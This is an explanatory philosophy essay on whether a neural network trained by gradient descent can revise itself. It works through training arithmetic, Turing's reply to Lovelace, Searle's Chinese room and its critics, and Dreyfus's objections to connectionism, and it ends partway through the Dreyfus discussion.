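# Can a neural network trained by gradient descent revise itself, or is it only changed by training?

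## How training changes a network, and what revising oneself would require

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a separate procedure runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from what the trainers asked for, and adjusts the weights so that later outputs come closer. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots all acquire their abilities this way.

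People describe the result in terms of human learning, saying that a network learns from its mistakes or corrects itself. Philosophers disagree about whether those words fit. A person who finds that she was wrong and changes her mind has done something, but a network may play no active part when its weights change. John Searle denied that a computer program has any meanings of its own to correct. Hubert Dreyfus held that the trainer, not the network, decides what counts as a mistake. Their opponents reply that training builds real representations inside a network, and some add that a network can come to represent itself. Much of this disagreement depends on what exactly happens in a training step.

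### One weight, one correction

Suppose a network has a single weight, 0.5, and multiplies its input by that weight to give its output. The trainer supplies an input of 2 and wants an output of 3, called the target. The network outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The loss is the number that measures how far off this is. A common choice is half the squared error, here ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if the weight went up. For this loss it equals the error times the input: (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. The minus sign means that a higher weight would give a lower loss. Gradient descent then applies a fixed update rule:

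new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9. The output for the same input rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 0.72. A second step takes the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.26. Further steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, where the output is exactly 3, the gradient is zero and the rule no longer changes the weight.

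At a learning rate of 0.5, the first step overshoots to a weight of 2.5, where the output is 5 and the loss is 2 again. The next step returns the weight to 0.5, and the weight alternates between these two values for as long as the program runs. At any higher learning rate, the error grows with each step.

Real networks have many layers, so a procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the loss. Suppose a second weight, equal to 1, multiplies the result of the first. The output is still 1 and the error still −2. The gradient for the second weight is the error times the number that reached that weight, −2 × 1 = −2. For the first weight, backpropagation passes the error back through the second weight (−2 × 1 = −2) and then multiplies it by the original input, 2, which gives −4. One pass from the output back to the input gives the gradient of every weight, however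 many layers there are. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus in an order that avoids repeating work.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a small network to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. The network had two hidden units between input and output, meaning units for which the trainer specifies no target. The weights began as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign on either side of the midpoint, in the ratio 1:2:4, so that only a mirror-image pattern cancelled to zero. The researchers had not specified this solution. They wrote that the "learning procedure must decide" when the hidden units should be active, which attributes the decision to the procedure rather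 than the network.

### Where the correction comes from

In the one-weight example, a person wrote down the target. This is supervised learning, which means training on inputs paired with the outputs the trainer wants. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the wanted output. If that probability was 0.2, the loss is about 1.6, and if it was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7.

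Language models are first trained with a variant in which nobody has to write targets. The procedure takes existing text, hides the next token (a word or piece of a word), and uses it as the target. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. The name can mislead, because the targets come from the text and the network does not supervise anything.

Reinforcement learning is different in a way that bears on the question of self-revision. The system acts, something scores the action with a number called the reward, and the update makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The basic rule, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, breaks it into three factors:

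change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The baseline is a reference level, often the average reward, and the last factor is the direction of parameter change that would make that action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) sets out the short piece of algebra behind the rule. The aim is to raise the average reward, which is the sum over actions of each action's probability times its reward. Differentiating this sum gives, for each action, its reward times the gradient of its probability. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is also an average over the actions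 the system chooses. The procedure can therefore estimate this gradient by letting the system act and recording the rewards, without needing the best action as an input.

In a toy example, a system chooses left or right with probability one half each. Its one parameter, which the logistic function turns into the probability of left, starts at zero. Both actions earn a reward of 1, the baseline is zero and the learning rate is 1. If the system goes left, the update raises the probability of left to about 0.62. If it goes right, the probability of left drops to about 0.38. Two copies that started out identical and received the same reward now differ because they acted differently. Averaged over many trials, the two updates cancel, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes single updates as noisy samples that become accurate only in large numbers. In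 any one run, though, the system's own actions determine which data change it.

The same holds for language models. In the common recipe Davis and Recht describe, the model generates responses to a sample of prompts, an external source (crowd workers or a checking program) labels them good or bad, and the model is fine-tuned on the result. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works. The updates look like those of supervised learning, except that the outputs come from "the model being optimized". In one version of the recipe, if none of the sampled answers is correct, the procedure skips the update and the model doesn't change. A model that never produces a correct answer doesn't improve through this kind of training unless an engineer can supply one.

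The system's behaviour selects the occasions on which it is changed, but the reward and the update rule still determine what each occasion does to it. Similarly, a pupil who attempts only the easy exercises influences his marks without marking his own paper.

### Who sets what

People who train networks make a number of choices that the network's weights then reflect.

| Choice | Who makes it | An instance |
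| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The trainers. In reinforcement learning they choose the prompts or the environment, and the system's actions fill in the rest | Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees |
| Loss | The trainers | For the same network they counted an output above 0.8 as fully "on", with no error |
| Reward | The trainers, directly or through a model that they fit to human preferences | Lambert notes that such a reward model gives designers more control than a fixed environment would |
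| Learning rate | The trainers | 0.005 for the first 20 sweeps through the family trees, 0.01 afterwards |
| Stopping point | The trainers | 1,500 sweeps |

Some of these choices are easy to overlook. Davis and Recht show that the way an algorithm rescales rewards alters the goal of training. The simplest version of REINFORCE maximises the average chance of a correct answer. GRPO, a popular algorithm that divides by the spread of the rewards, maximises something close to the arcsine of the square root of that chance. Davis and Recht found no rigorous reason to prefer one goal to the other. Designers also commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model and set its strength by hand.

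A model's weights usually stay fixed once it is deployed. A user's conversation changes only the text the model reads, so any adaptation within the conversation (in-context learning, which some researchers count as a kind of revision) is lost when the model no longer has that text. To make a lasting change, the company that runs the model trains it again.

### What training optimises and what the network does

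After training, the one-weight network multiplies its input by 1.5, so an input of 4 gives an output of 6. The network doesn't contain the target, the loss or the learning rate, which were part of a training process that has now stopped. At least in this case, it is therefore wrong to say that the trained network is trying to reduce its error, because the training process did the searching.

A larger network can learn more than its loss directly covers. In the family-tree experiment, the loss covered 100 of the 104 triples of the form "Colin, has aunt, Jennifer", but the trained network also got the other four right. Each person had a separate input that didn't indicate age or nationality. Even so, one hidden unit came to track a person's generation, and another tracked whether the person was in the English or the Italian family. The loss didn't directly reward these features, which developed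 because they helped the network get the 100 training triples right.

Training can also produce behaviour that the designers don't want. Lambert observes that a model trained only to predict text may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are common in its data. This scores well on the objective but is useless to someone who wants an answer. Further training on pairs of instructions and answers corrects this. But the reward in later stages is what Lambert calls "at best a proxy", and a model trained too hard on a proxy gets worse at what people wanted even as its score improves.

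So the objective is poor evidence about what goes on inside a trained network. A network trained to minimise a loss need not care about the loss or contain anything like a goal. It may still contain a process that assesses the network's own outputs, since training might produce one if it would lower the loss. We could find out only by examining the network.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

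The suspicion that machines only do what people make them do is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

The mathematician Alan Turing gave several answers to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that the evidence she had gave her no reason to credit the engine with more, but did not prove a limit on all machines. He also argued that a person's original work may grow from a seed planted by teaching. His best-known answer is that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do.

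The reply from surprise is weak, because surprise depends on what the observer expected. Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, objects in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) that Turing replaced the question of whether a machine can originate anything with the question of whether it can surprise us. On her account, to originate something is to question and change the rules or conventions one was given, while remaining intelligible to those who share them. She grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at Go, made a move that astonished experts, but points out that the rules already allowed it. Turing partly conceded the point, since he expected critics to credit the surprise to a mental act of his own. Delacroix's standard is demanding, however, and most human corrections don't meet it because they challenge no convention. Someone who notices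 and corrects a slip in her arithmetic, for example, has revised something without originating anything.

Turing's better answer comes later in the paper, where he proposes building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Events shortly before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and events that led to a reward would become more likely. This is close to the policy-gradient rule, which came four decades later, and Turing noted that it doesn't presuppose any feelings in the machine. He also saw that if a teacher can reach a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of them, so he wanted a language for giving orders as well. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it does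 only what someone knows how to order.

Turing then raised a difficulty with his own idea. A machine's rules of operation are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. If so, they cannot change, and it is hard to see how a machine could learn. Turing agreed that these rules are "time-invariant", but said that learning changes other, more modest rules, which have only "an ephemeral validity". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

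The one-weight network fits this exactly. "Multiply the input by 0.5" was an ephemeral rule, and the next step changed it to "multiply the input by 0.9". The rule that made the change, old weight minus learning rate times gradient, stayed the same. The comparison with the Constitution fits less well, because the Constitution contains a procedure for amending itself and amendments have altered it, while in ordinary training no gradient step changes the update rule.

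Turing's distinction resolves the paradox, because a machine can change while the rules governing its changes stay fixed. But a riverbank also changes under fixed rules, so the distinction leaves open whether the changes are ever the machine's own doing. Turing thought that a machine might soon observe the results of its own behaviour and "modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively", but he did not say whose purpose it would be.

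### Four conditions for self-revision

A clear case of revision makes a useful standard. A walker's map shows a footbridge half a mile upstream, and she believes it is there. When she reaches the spot, she sees only water. The map may be out of date, or she may have misjudged where she is. She checks the map's date, takes a bearing on a church tower, and concludes that she is in the right place and the bridge is gone. She stops believing there is a bridge there and plans another route.

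Four things are true of her. They are not an established theory, and not all the writers in this dispute use these terms, but most of their arguments are for or against one of the four.

1. Content: she has states that are about something. Her belief is about a bridge.
2. Detection: she registers that one of them is wrong. The river in front of her does not match what she believed.
3. Evaluation: she assesses whether and how to change. The mismatch alone did not tell her whether to give up her belief about the bridge or her belief about her position.
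4. Authorship: the change happens because of that assessment.

If the last of these had been missing, for example because a hypnotist had removed her belief in the bridge the night before, she would have ended up with the same true opinion without revising anything.

A state with content is about something, which philosophers call intentionality, and they distinguish two kinds. The blue line on the map is about a river because mapmakers and readers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The walker's belief, on the usual view, is about the bridge without anybody having to read it that way, so its intentionality is original, or "intrinsic", as some authors call it. Turing came close to this point when he distinguished errors of functioning, which are breakdowns, from errors of conclusion, such as typing a false equation, which can arise only "when some meaning is attached to the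 output signals". In the one-weight example, the arithmetic of the update would be the same whether 2 and 3 stood for a house's rooms and its price or for hours and miles. If people attach all the meaning, then what the network got wrong is also something people attached to it. Much of the dispute is over whether this remains true of networks with billions of weights that were trained on human language.

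Evaluation involves the difference between a mere cause of a belief, which brings it about, and a reason, which counts in favour of it. The same thing can be both, as when the bearing on the church tower both supported the walker's conclusion and produced it. The hypnotist's words would have produced the conclusion without supporting it. One sign that a person is responding to a reason is that the response ends when the reason no longer holds. If the walker had learned that her compass was faulty, she would have reconsidered her conclusion. Turing drew a similar line between rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on, and laws of behaviour, such as that a man will squeak if pinched. Jerry Fodor applied the idea to learning by distinguishing rational from brute-causal learning. In the one-weight example, the gradient of −4 clearly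 caused the weight to rise, and the trainer had a reason for wanting it to rise, but it is harder to say what it would mean for the network to have had a reason.

Whether a network can revise itself also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. In supervised training, the network never receives the target. A separate program subtracts the target from the output, computes the gradient and updates the weights. If the system is the network alone, the error is detected outside it. If the system also includes the training program, it does compare its outputs with a target and change itself based on the result, though the choice of target and the update rule still come from outside. A critic will object that the wider boundary settles the question by definition, and a defender can reply that the narrower one does too.

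## Searle: a network has no meanings of its own to revise

The walker at the river could revise her belief about the bridge because she had a belief to revise. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program never gives a computer states like beliefs, however well it performs. He aimed the argument at programs written by hand, and ten years later he extended it to neural networks. If the argument works, it applies to a network's training as much as to the trained network.

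### The Chinese room

Searle's example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program can use stored information about restaurants to answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although nothing in the story states this. Searle objected to what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind.

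To test that view, he imagined doing the computer's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match signs in one batch with signs in another, purely by their shapes, and which signs to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the signs he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

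The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, whereas the Chinese is to him "just so many meaningless squiggles". He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands none of the Chinese, so Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand it by running the program either. He wrote that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", so its figures mean something only to the people who use it.

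### The argument from axioms

A decade later, Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument into three premises, which he called axioms, and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic. They specify how to handle symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.

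Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Most of the dispute is about the premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Searle supported it with the Chinese room, and added a variation in which the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the signs as moves in a chess game, while someone looking in through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. The man shuffles the signs the same way on every reading, so the shuffling can't determine which reading is correct.

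Searle's Chinese room argument shows at most that running a program doesn't guarantee content. To conclude that actual networks have none, we also need to assume that nothing else about them supplies it. Searle thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and he left open whether silicon chips might do so too. He held that brains cause minds, so anything else that produced a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the relevant powers of brains. In his view, running a program doesn't supply those powers, just as a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest a pizza. He also conceded that there is no logical reason why a computer, which gives off heat and a humming noise, could not give off consciousness too. He considered that scientifically out of the question, but said that the Chinese room was not an argument against it.

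### Water pipes and a gym

In the brain simulator reply, some critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that would simulate, synapse by synapse, what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. They asked how anyone could deny that this program understands the story but accept that the speaker does. Searle thought this an odd defence of strong AI, which was supposed to explain the mind without needing to know how the brain works.

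In his main answer, the man operates a system of water pipes instead of manipulating signs, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. He follows English instructions for which valves to open when he receives particular Chinese signs, and the answer eventually comes out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that if someone suspects the two together do, the man could in principle work all the valves in his imagination. He argued that the simulation reproduces the pattern of the neurons' firing but not their power to produce intentional states.

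Neural networks gained a following in the 1980s under the name of connectionism, and in 1990 Searle answered its supporters with the Chinese gym. He imagined a hall full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's units and connections. "With appropriate adjustments" the hall could give correct answers in Chinese, but none of the men knows a word of it, and Searle saw no way for the hall as a whole to learn what any word means. His second argument was that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can, and most people ran their networks on serial computers anyway. The man in the original Chinese room could therefore do the network's calculations by hand without understanding any more Chinese than before.

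### A room whose occupant corrects the rules

Training falls under the "appropriate adjustments." Searle did not work these out, so the room described next applies his argument but does not come from his text.

Next to each Chinese question, the rule book now lists possible answers with a score for each, and the occupant hands out the answer with the highest score. For the question about the burned hamburger, one sign has a score of 1 and another has a score of 0. The occupant doesn't know that the first means "yes" and the second means "no". He hands out the first, and a slip of paper comes back with the second sign on it.

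Another set of English instructions tells him what to do with the slip. He turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. He subtracts each probability from its score, then adds 1 to the score of the sign on the slip. This is one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1, on the usual logarithmic loss. The scores are now 0.27 and 0.73, and the next time he sees the question he hands out the sign for "no".

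People outside might say he has learned that the man in the story didn't eat the hamburger, but he knows only that one number went down and another went up. The mismatch he noticed was only between two shapes, and he would have noticed the same one if the signs had stood for chess moves. If the people outside had sent the wrong slip by accident, he would have made the wrong correction just as readily. But when someone tells him that his answer about an English story is wrong, he can reread the story and decide that the critic is mistaken.

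This occupant does the work of both the network and the training program. Counting the procedure that computes the error as part of the system therefore doesn't answer Searle's objection. If the calculation that produces an answer has no meaning for the system, a second calculation of the same kind that alters numbers in the first doesn't give it any. A network would then fail the content condition, and the other three conditions for self-revision would not arise. Nothing in it would be about a hamburger, so nothing in it could be wrong about one. It would have no error of its own to detect, and no assessment that could lead to a change. Saying that it corrected itself would be like saying that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, which Searle regarded as a harmless metaphor that comes from our habit of treating tools as extensions of our purposes.

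Training gives some reason to doubt one of Searle's claims. He wrote that the intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them, and Keshet argued from derived intentionality again in 2026. Programmers wrote the rules in the 1980 story, but the score of 0.73 came from repeated corrections by people who understood Chinese, and nobody needs to know what it contributes. Fred Dretske argued that learning can give an internal state content of its own. If he was right, those corrections could have given the network meanings that don't depend on the minds of its programmers and users.

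Searle would probably have given the same answer he gave to the suggestion that a computer in a robot, with a camera and moving limbs, would understand. He imagined himself inside the robot, receiving signs from the camera and sending out signs that moved the arms. He would not know that the signs came from a camera or moved anything, so to him they would only be more signs. In the same way, the history of corrections would reach the person in the room only as slips of paper.

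### The occupant and the whole system

Many people respond to the Chinese room by saying that the man is only one part of a system, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of signs, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle called this the systems reply. He answered that the man could memorise the rules and the signs, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

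Some defenders said that the man would then contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only which symbol follows which. He added that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand too, since it can be described as processing information.

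*The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (Copeland, 1993) argues that Searle's original Chinese room argument is invalid. The argument infers that the system does not understand Chinese from the fact that the man inside it does not. This is like inferring that a firm has no foreign customers because its cleaner has never sold anything abroad. Copeland did not claim that the system understands Chinese, and he agreed with Searle that the systems reply merely assumes it does.

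Having the man memorise everything makes the argument valid only with the extra premise that if a person can't do something, no part of him can do it. In Copeland's counterexample, researchers kidnap a man and, without impairing his faculties, imprint a program for proving theorems of logic on a small area of his brain. Formulas go in and proofs come out on a screen in front of him. They mean nothing to him, yet part of him is proving theorems. If Searle insisted that the man must be able to prove them without realising it, he could no longer rely on the report of the man in the Chinese room that he doesn't understand Chinese.

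One could try to limit the premise to understanding, on the grounds that the patch of brain proves theorems without understanding them, just as an adding machine adds without understanding. Copeland doubted this would work, and pointed out that Searle himself was willing to say that his brain understands English. The restricted premise may still be true, but the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't establish it, so it needs a separate argument.

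The step from parts to whole is easier to see in the gym. Copeland imagines the players passing coloured tokens to one another, green for connections that excite a unit and red for those that inhibit it. Each player has a list of how many tokens to give to whom, and the players change their lists during training as the trainer shouts instructions. No player will learn Chinese this way, but it doesn't follow that the whole arrangement can't learn it.

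Copeland's second objection is that even if the gym understands nothing, the network might, because the gym only simulates it. Searle had warned against confusing simulations with what they simulate. An exact simulation of a computation would also perform that computation, but a hall of people could not exactly simulate a network of the necessary size.

In *The Failures of Computationalism*, a reply to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Searle (1993) denied that the gym was an answer to the systems reply. He used it to show that copying a network's form in another material doesn't copy what neurons cause. Messenger boys could play the molecules of a neurotransmitter, and witches could play cocaine by pushing the boys away from desks that stand for receptors. The gym would not feel a cocaine high, however precise the performance.

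Searle also rejected the comparison with ordinary wholes that have properties their parts lack. Water molecules cause water to be liquid, and neurons cause a brain to be conscious. According to strong AI, however, running the right program doesn't cause understanding but constitutes it. Searle wanted defenders of the systems reply to explain how the system gets from syntax to semantics. That is a fair demand on anyone who claims that the room understands, but Copeland doesn't claim this, so his objection to the inference stands without an explanation.

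### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland replied to Searle in *Could a Machine Think?*, published in the same 1990 issue of *Scientific American* as his article. They agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but objected that nobody knows whether syntax can suffice for semantics, and that Searle's premise comes close to assuming his conclusion.

The Churchlands illustrated this with an imaginary critic of James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are not enough for luminance. As proof, he has a man wave a magnet in a dark room, which stays dark. The critic is wrong because the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for anyone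 to see them. They thought Searle was likewise exploiting our ignorance of what meaning is.

Searle answered that electromagnetic waves have physical effects for science to investigate, whereas 0s and 1s, considered as symbols, have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. If the critic appeals to the physical computer instead, the explanation depends on the hardware, which is irrelevant according to strong AI. This answer is effective against strong AI as he defined it. But someone can believe that trained networks have content without believing that the program alone provides it, since connections to the world or a history of learning might matter as well. That person would find it harder to avoid his question about which meaning the symbols would give off, Chinese or chess.

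The Churchlands also objected to the size of the gym. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with some 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, so a faithful copy would take at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They thought the reasonable starting assumption was that such a copy, if someone did assemble it, would think, since the brain understands English even though no single neuron does.

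### Meaning above the level of computation

The Churchlands also defended networks by arguing that they turn one pattern of activity into another and don't manipulate symbols by rules. In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Chalmers (1992) considered it hasty to conclude that Searle's argument doesn't apply to networks, since they are computational systems and usually run as programs. He looked instead at where the meaning is supposed to be.

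In a traditional program, the token ELEPHANT is what the program manipulates and also what represents elephants. Nothing inside the token ties it to elephants, so APPLE would work equally well as a label. In the networks Chalmers had in mind, the computation operates on single units and connections, which represent nothing individually. A pattern across many units represents an elephant, and the details of the pattern affect what the network does. If someone swapped the elephant pattern with the dog pattern, the network would stop working properly, and changing the weights to compensate would disturb its other representations. In the family-tree network, the input units are arbitrary labels, but the hidden units are not.

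Chalmers also offered the brain as a counterexample to Searle's premise. Neurons follow the laws of physics without regard to meaning, yet brains have contents. He suggested a weaker principle, that syntax at one level does not suffice for semantics at the same level. Searle could reply that he never denied that brains follow rules, only that their contents come from following them. Still, the example shows that a training update could change something meaningful at a higher level even if its arithmetic is meaningless at the level of single weights. It does not show that updates do this, and Chalmers admitted that the emergence of semantics from syntax is "indeed a mystery", as it is in the brain.

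Part of Searle's chess problem also remains, because a network's internal structure rules out many interpretations without selecting one. Suppose we relabel the people in the family trees as employees of two firms, and the family relations as relations between colleagues. The training examples keep the same form, so training from the same starting weights gives the same network. The unit that tracked generation now tracks something like seniority.

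A connection to the world might further narrow the possible interpretations of a network's states. Harnad (1993), in *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets*, accepted that the Chinese room refutes the idea that computation alone is enough. He argued that a system would escape Searle's argument if transducers, which convert physical stimuli such as light into signals, supplied sensory data and neural networks sorted the data into categories. If elephants reliably produced a state, it would be difficult to reinterpret that state as being about chess. This defence does not cover a network that learns from text alone.

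Searle called the proposal speculative neurophysiology because nothing known about how brains cause cognition suggested that transducers and networks would be enough. Harnad replied that causal contact with objects is more than syntax, but granted that such contact might not produce intrinsic meaning. He thought neither evidence nor logic could settle the matter.

If Searle's critics are right, and a hidden pattern in the family-tree network really is about Colin's generation, then the network can be wrong about Colin. But the replies to Searle don't show that the network's own assessment helps change its weights. The walker's belief had content too, but the hypnotist removed it without her revising it.

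## Dreyfus: the trainer, not the network, decides what counts as a mistake

Even if some of a network's states are about something, someone or something has to register that a state is wrong before it can be corrected. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, argued that in supervised learning people do this. Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had spent nearly thirty years arguing against attempts to write down common sense as facts and rules, and by 1992 he thought those attempts had failed. In a new introduction to the book, first published in 1972, he turned to the neural networks that were replacing them.

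Dreyfus liked much about neural networks. A network can learn to respond to situations without anyone first working out a theory of them, and Brey (2001) points out that this suits Dreyfus's view of intelligence as mostly know-how. But his objections to networks concern who supplies the standard of correctness. They don't depend on rules, although *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a critique of deep learning in the same philosophical tradition, reports that AI practitioners often dismiss Dreyfus because they no longer use rules.

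### Whose intelligence is in the weights

In their 1992 paper *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart note that trainers choose the features that describe a situation and how to encode them, as well as the data and the targets. In the book, Hubert concluded that the intelligence comes from "the person who decides which cases are good examples", and training only stores that person's judgement in the weights.

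Dreyfus concluded that a network can't recognise when what it has learned is inappropriate to a situation. A human user has to notice the failure, then either change the target outputs for old cases or supply new cases.

Dreyfus's hardest case was the oil crisis of 1973, when the world changed so abruptly that even the trainer might no longer have known the right answers. He didn't describe a particular network, so suppose one forecasts a dealer's sales of large cars from the season and the town's average income, and was trained on sales from the 1960s. Then the price of oil roughly quadruples and buyers turn to smaller cars. The season and incomes look the same as before, so the network makes the same forecasts. Its weights stay as they are until someone compares the forecasts with the sales, decides the gap is more than bad luck, and trains it again. For the first few months there is little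 to train it on, because nobody knows yet how many large cars people will buy at the new oil price.

Dreyfus called the learning ability of networks "almost illusory". That is too strong, because he did not separate where a network's competence comes from and whether the network can detect the limits of that competence. A medical student's teachers choose the cases she learns from, yet she may later meet a patient who fits none of them and realise it. A trainer could similarly include some strange cases in a network's training and make "don't know" the correct output for them. Dreyfus could answer that the network's caution is really the trainer's intelligence, but then the student's caution is really her teachers' intelligence too. Whether a network can detect a bad fit is a factual question about that network, and Dreyfus was probably right about the networks of 1992.

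### The same examples fit many rules

The Dreyfus brothers had published a more general argument four years earlier, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They start from a premise everyone in the field accepts, that an intelligent network must generalise. If it has learned to give a certain output for some inputs, it should give the same output for other inputs of the same type. But it isn't obvious what counts as the same type. Intelligence tests ask people to continue sequences such as 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if each number doubles the last, and 14 if the gaps grow by two. Most people share a sense of which answer is more natural. If a network gives the other one, its designer will say that it failed to generalise, but one could equally say that it was following a different rule all along and that its earlier answers hadn't revealed the difference.

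In their best-known illustration, the army wanted a network that could spot tanks hidden among trees, so researchers photographed a wood without tanks and then the same wood with them. The network learned to tell the two sets apart and also did well on photographs kept out of training, but it failed completely on a new batch. Eventually someone noticed that the sun had been shining in the original pictures with tanks and the sky had been cloudy in the others, which meant the network had learned to detect shadows.

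Dreyfus told this story as fact in his book, but he and his brother called it a legend in a paper published the same year. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which contradict one another. The tanks were in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others, and in one the two rolls of film had been developed differently. It concludes that the episode probably never happened, and that the story grew out of a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes Fredkin's recollection that, after a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, he said the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one.

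The legend isn't evidence of how often this goes wrong, but a very small network shows that it can. The network has two inputs, one that is 1 if there is a tank and one that is 1 if the sun is out. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Its training examples include only tanks in sunshine, where the wanted output is 1, and empty woods under cloud, where the wanted output is 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these examples perfectly.

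Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount here, because the two inputs are always equal. So the starting weights determine which rule the network ends up with:

| Starting weights (tank, sun) | Final weights | Output for a tank under cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, −0.2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| −0.2, 0.8 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Both networks have a loss of zero, so training would not correct either one. Only someone who cares about tanks and not about the weather would call the second one mistaken. She could correct it by adding a photograph of a tank on a cloudy day to the training set, but she would have to think of that herself.

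Dreyfus and Dreyfus made the same point about real networks in 1992. Two networks with different starting weights can agree on every training case but respond completely differently to new ones. They had reported in 1988 that, with some random starting weights, even the family-tree network seemed to learn its facts without obviously using features like generation and nationality.

Designers can reduce the problem by building a network so that it can learn only certain kinds of rule. The brothers objected that the network would then generalise "only on the designer's terms" and would lack the common sense to adapt when the context changed. Convolutional networks, which became the standard design for recognising images, are an example, because the designer makes them process every small area of a picture in the same way.

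More data doesn't remove the difficulty either, because a learner also has to know which data matter. Dreyfus imagined a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics. The manager replaces batter A with batter B, who hits a home run, but the owner complains because B has the lower batting average. The manager says that B does better in day games, and the owner replies that B does worse against left-handed pitchers. All these statistics are correct, but to know which is relevant, the manager must already see what kind of situation he is in. A program could keep statistics on every combination of features, but twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations.

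Dreyfus wrote that connectionism was probably just getting "its deserved chance to fail", and he and his brother claimed that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, starting connections and socialisation to generalise as we do. Later results count against this view. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, notes that networks without these similarities to a brain now translate, summarise and converse, although they also fail in ways that people don't. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the network calculates how much each word in a text should affect how it processes the others, rather than keeping a separate tally for each combination of features. *The Metaphysics We Train* accepts that this appears to solve the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, but objects that the network computes relevance without caring about anything.

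The forecast was wrong, but the point about the tank network still holds. If a network generalises as we do, we don't need to correct its results. When it generalises differently, we call the difference an error because it isn't what we wanted.

### Reward and the sense of what is appropriate

Dreyfus knew that supervised learning wasn't the only way to train a network. He wanted a system that learns on its own to cope with its surroundings and changes its responses when those surroundings change. He considered reinforcement learning a small step towards such a system, because the reward changes when conditions do.

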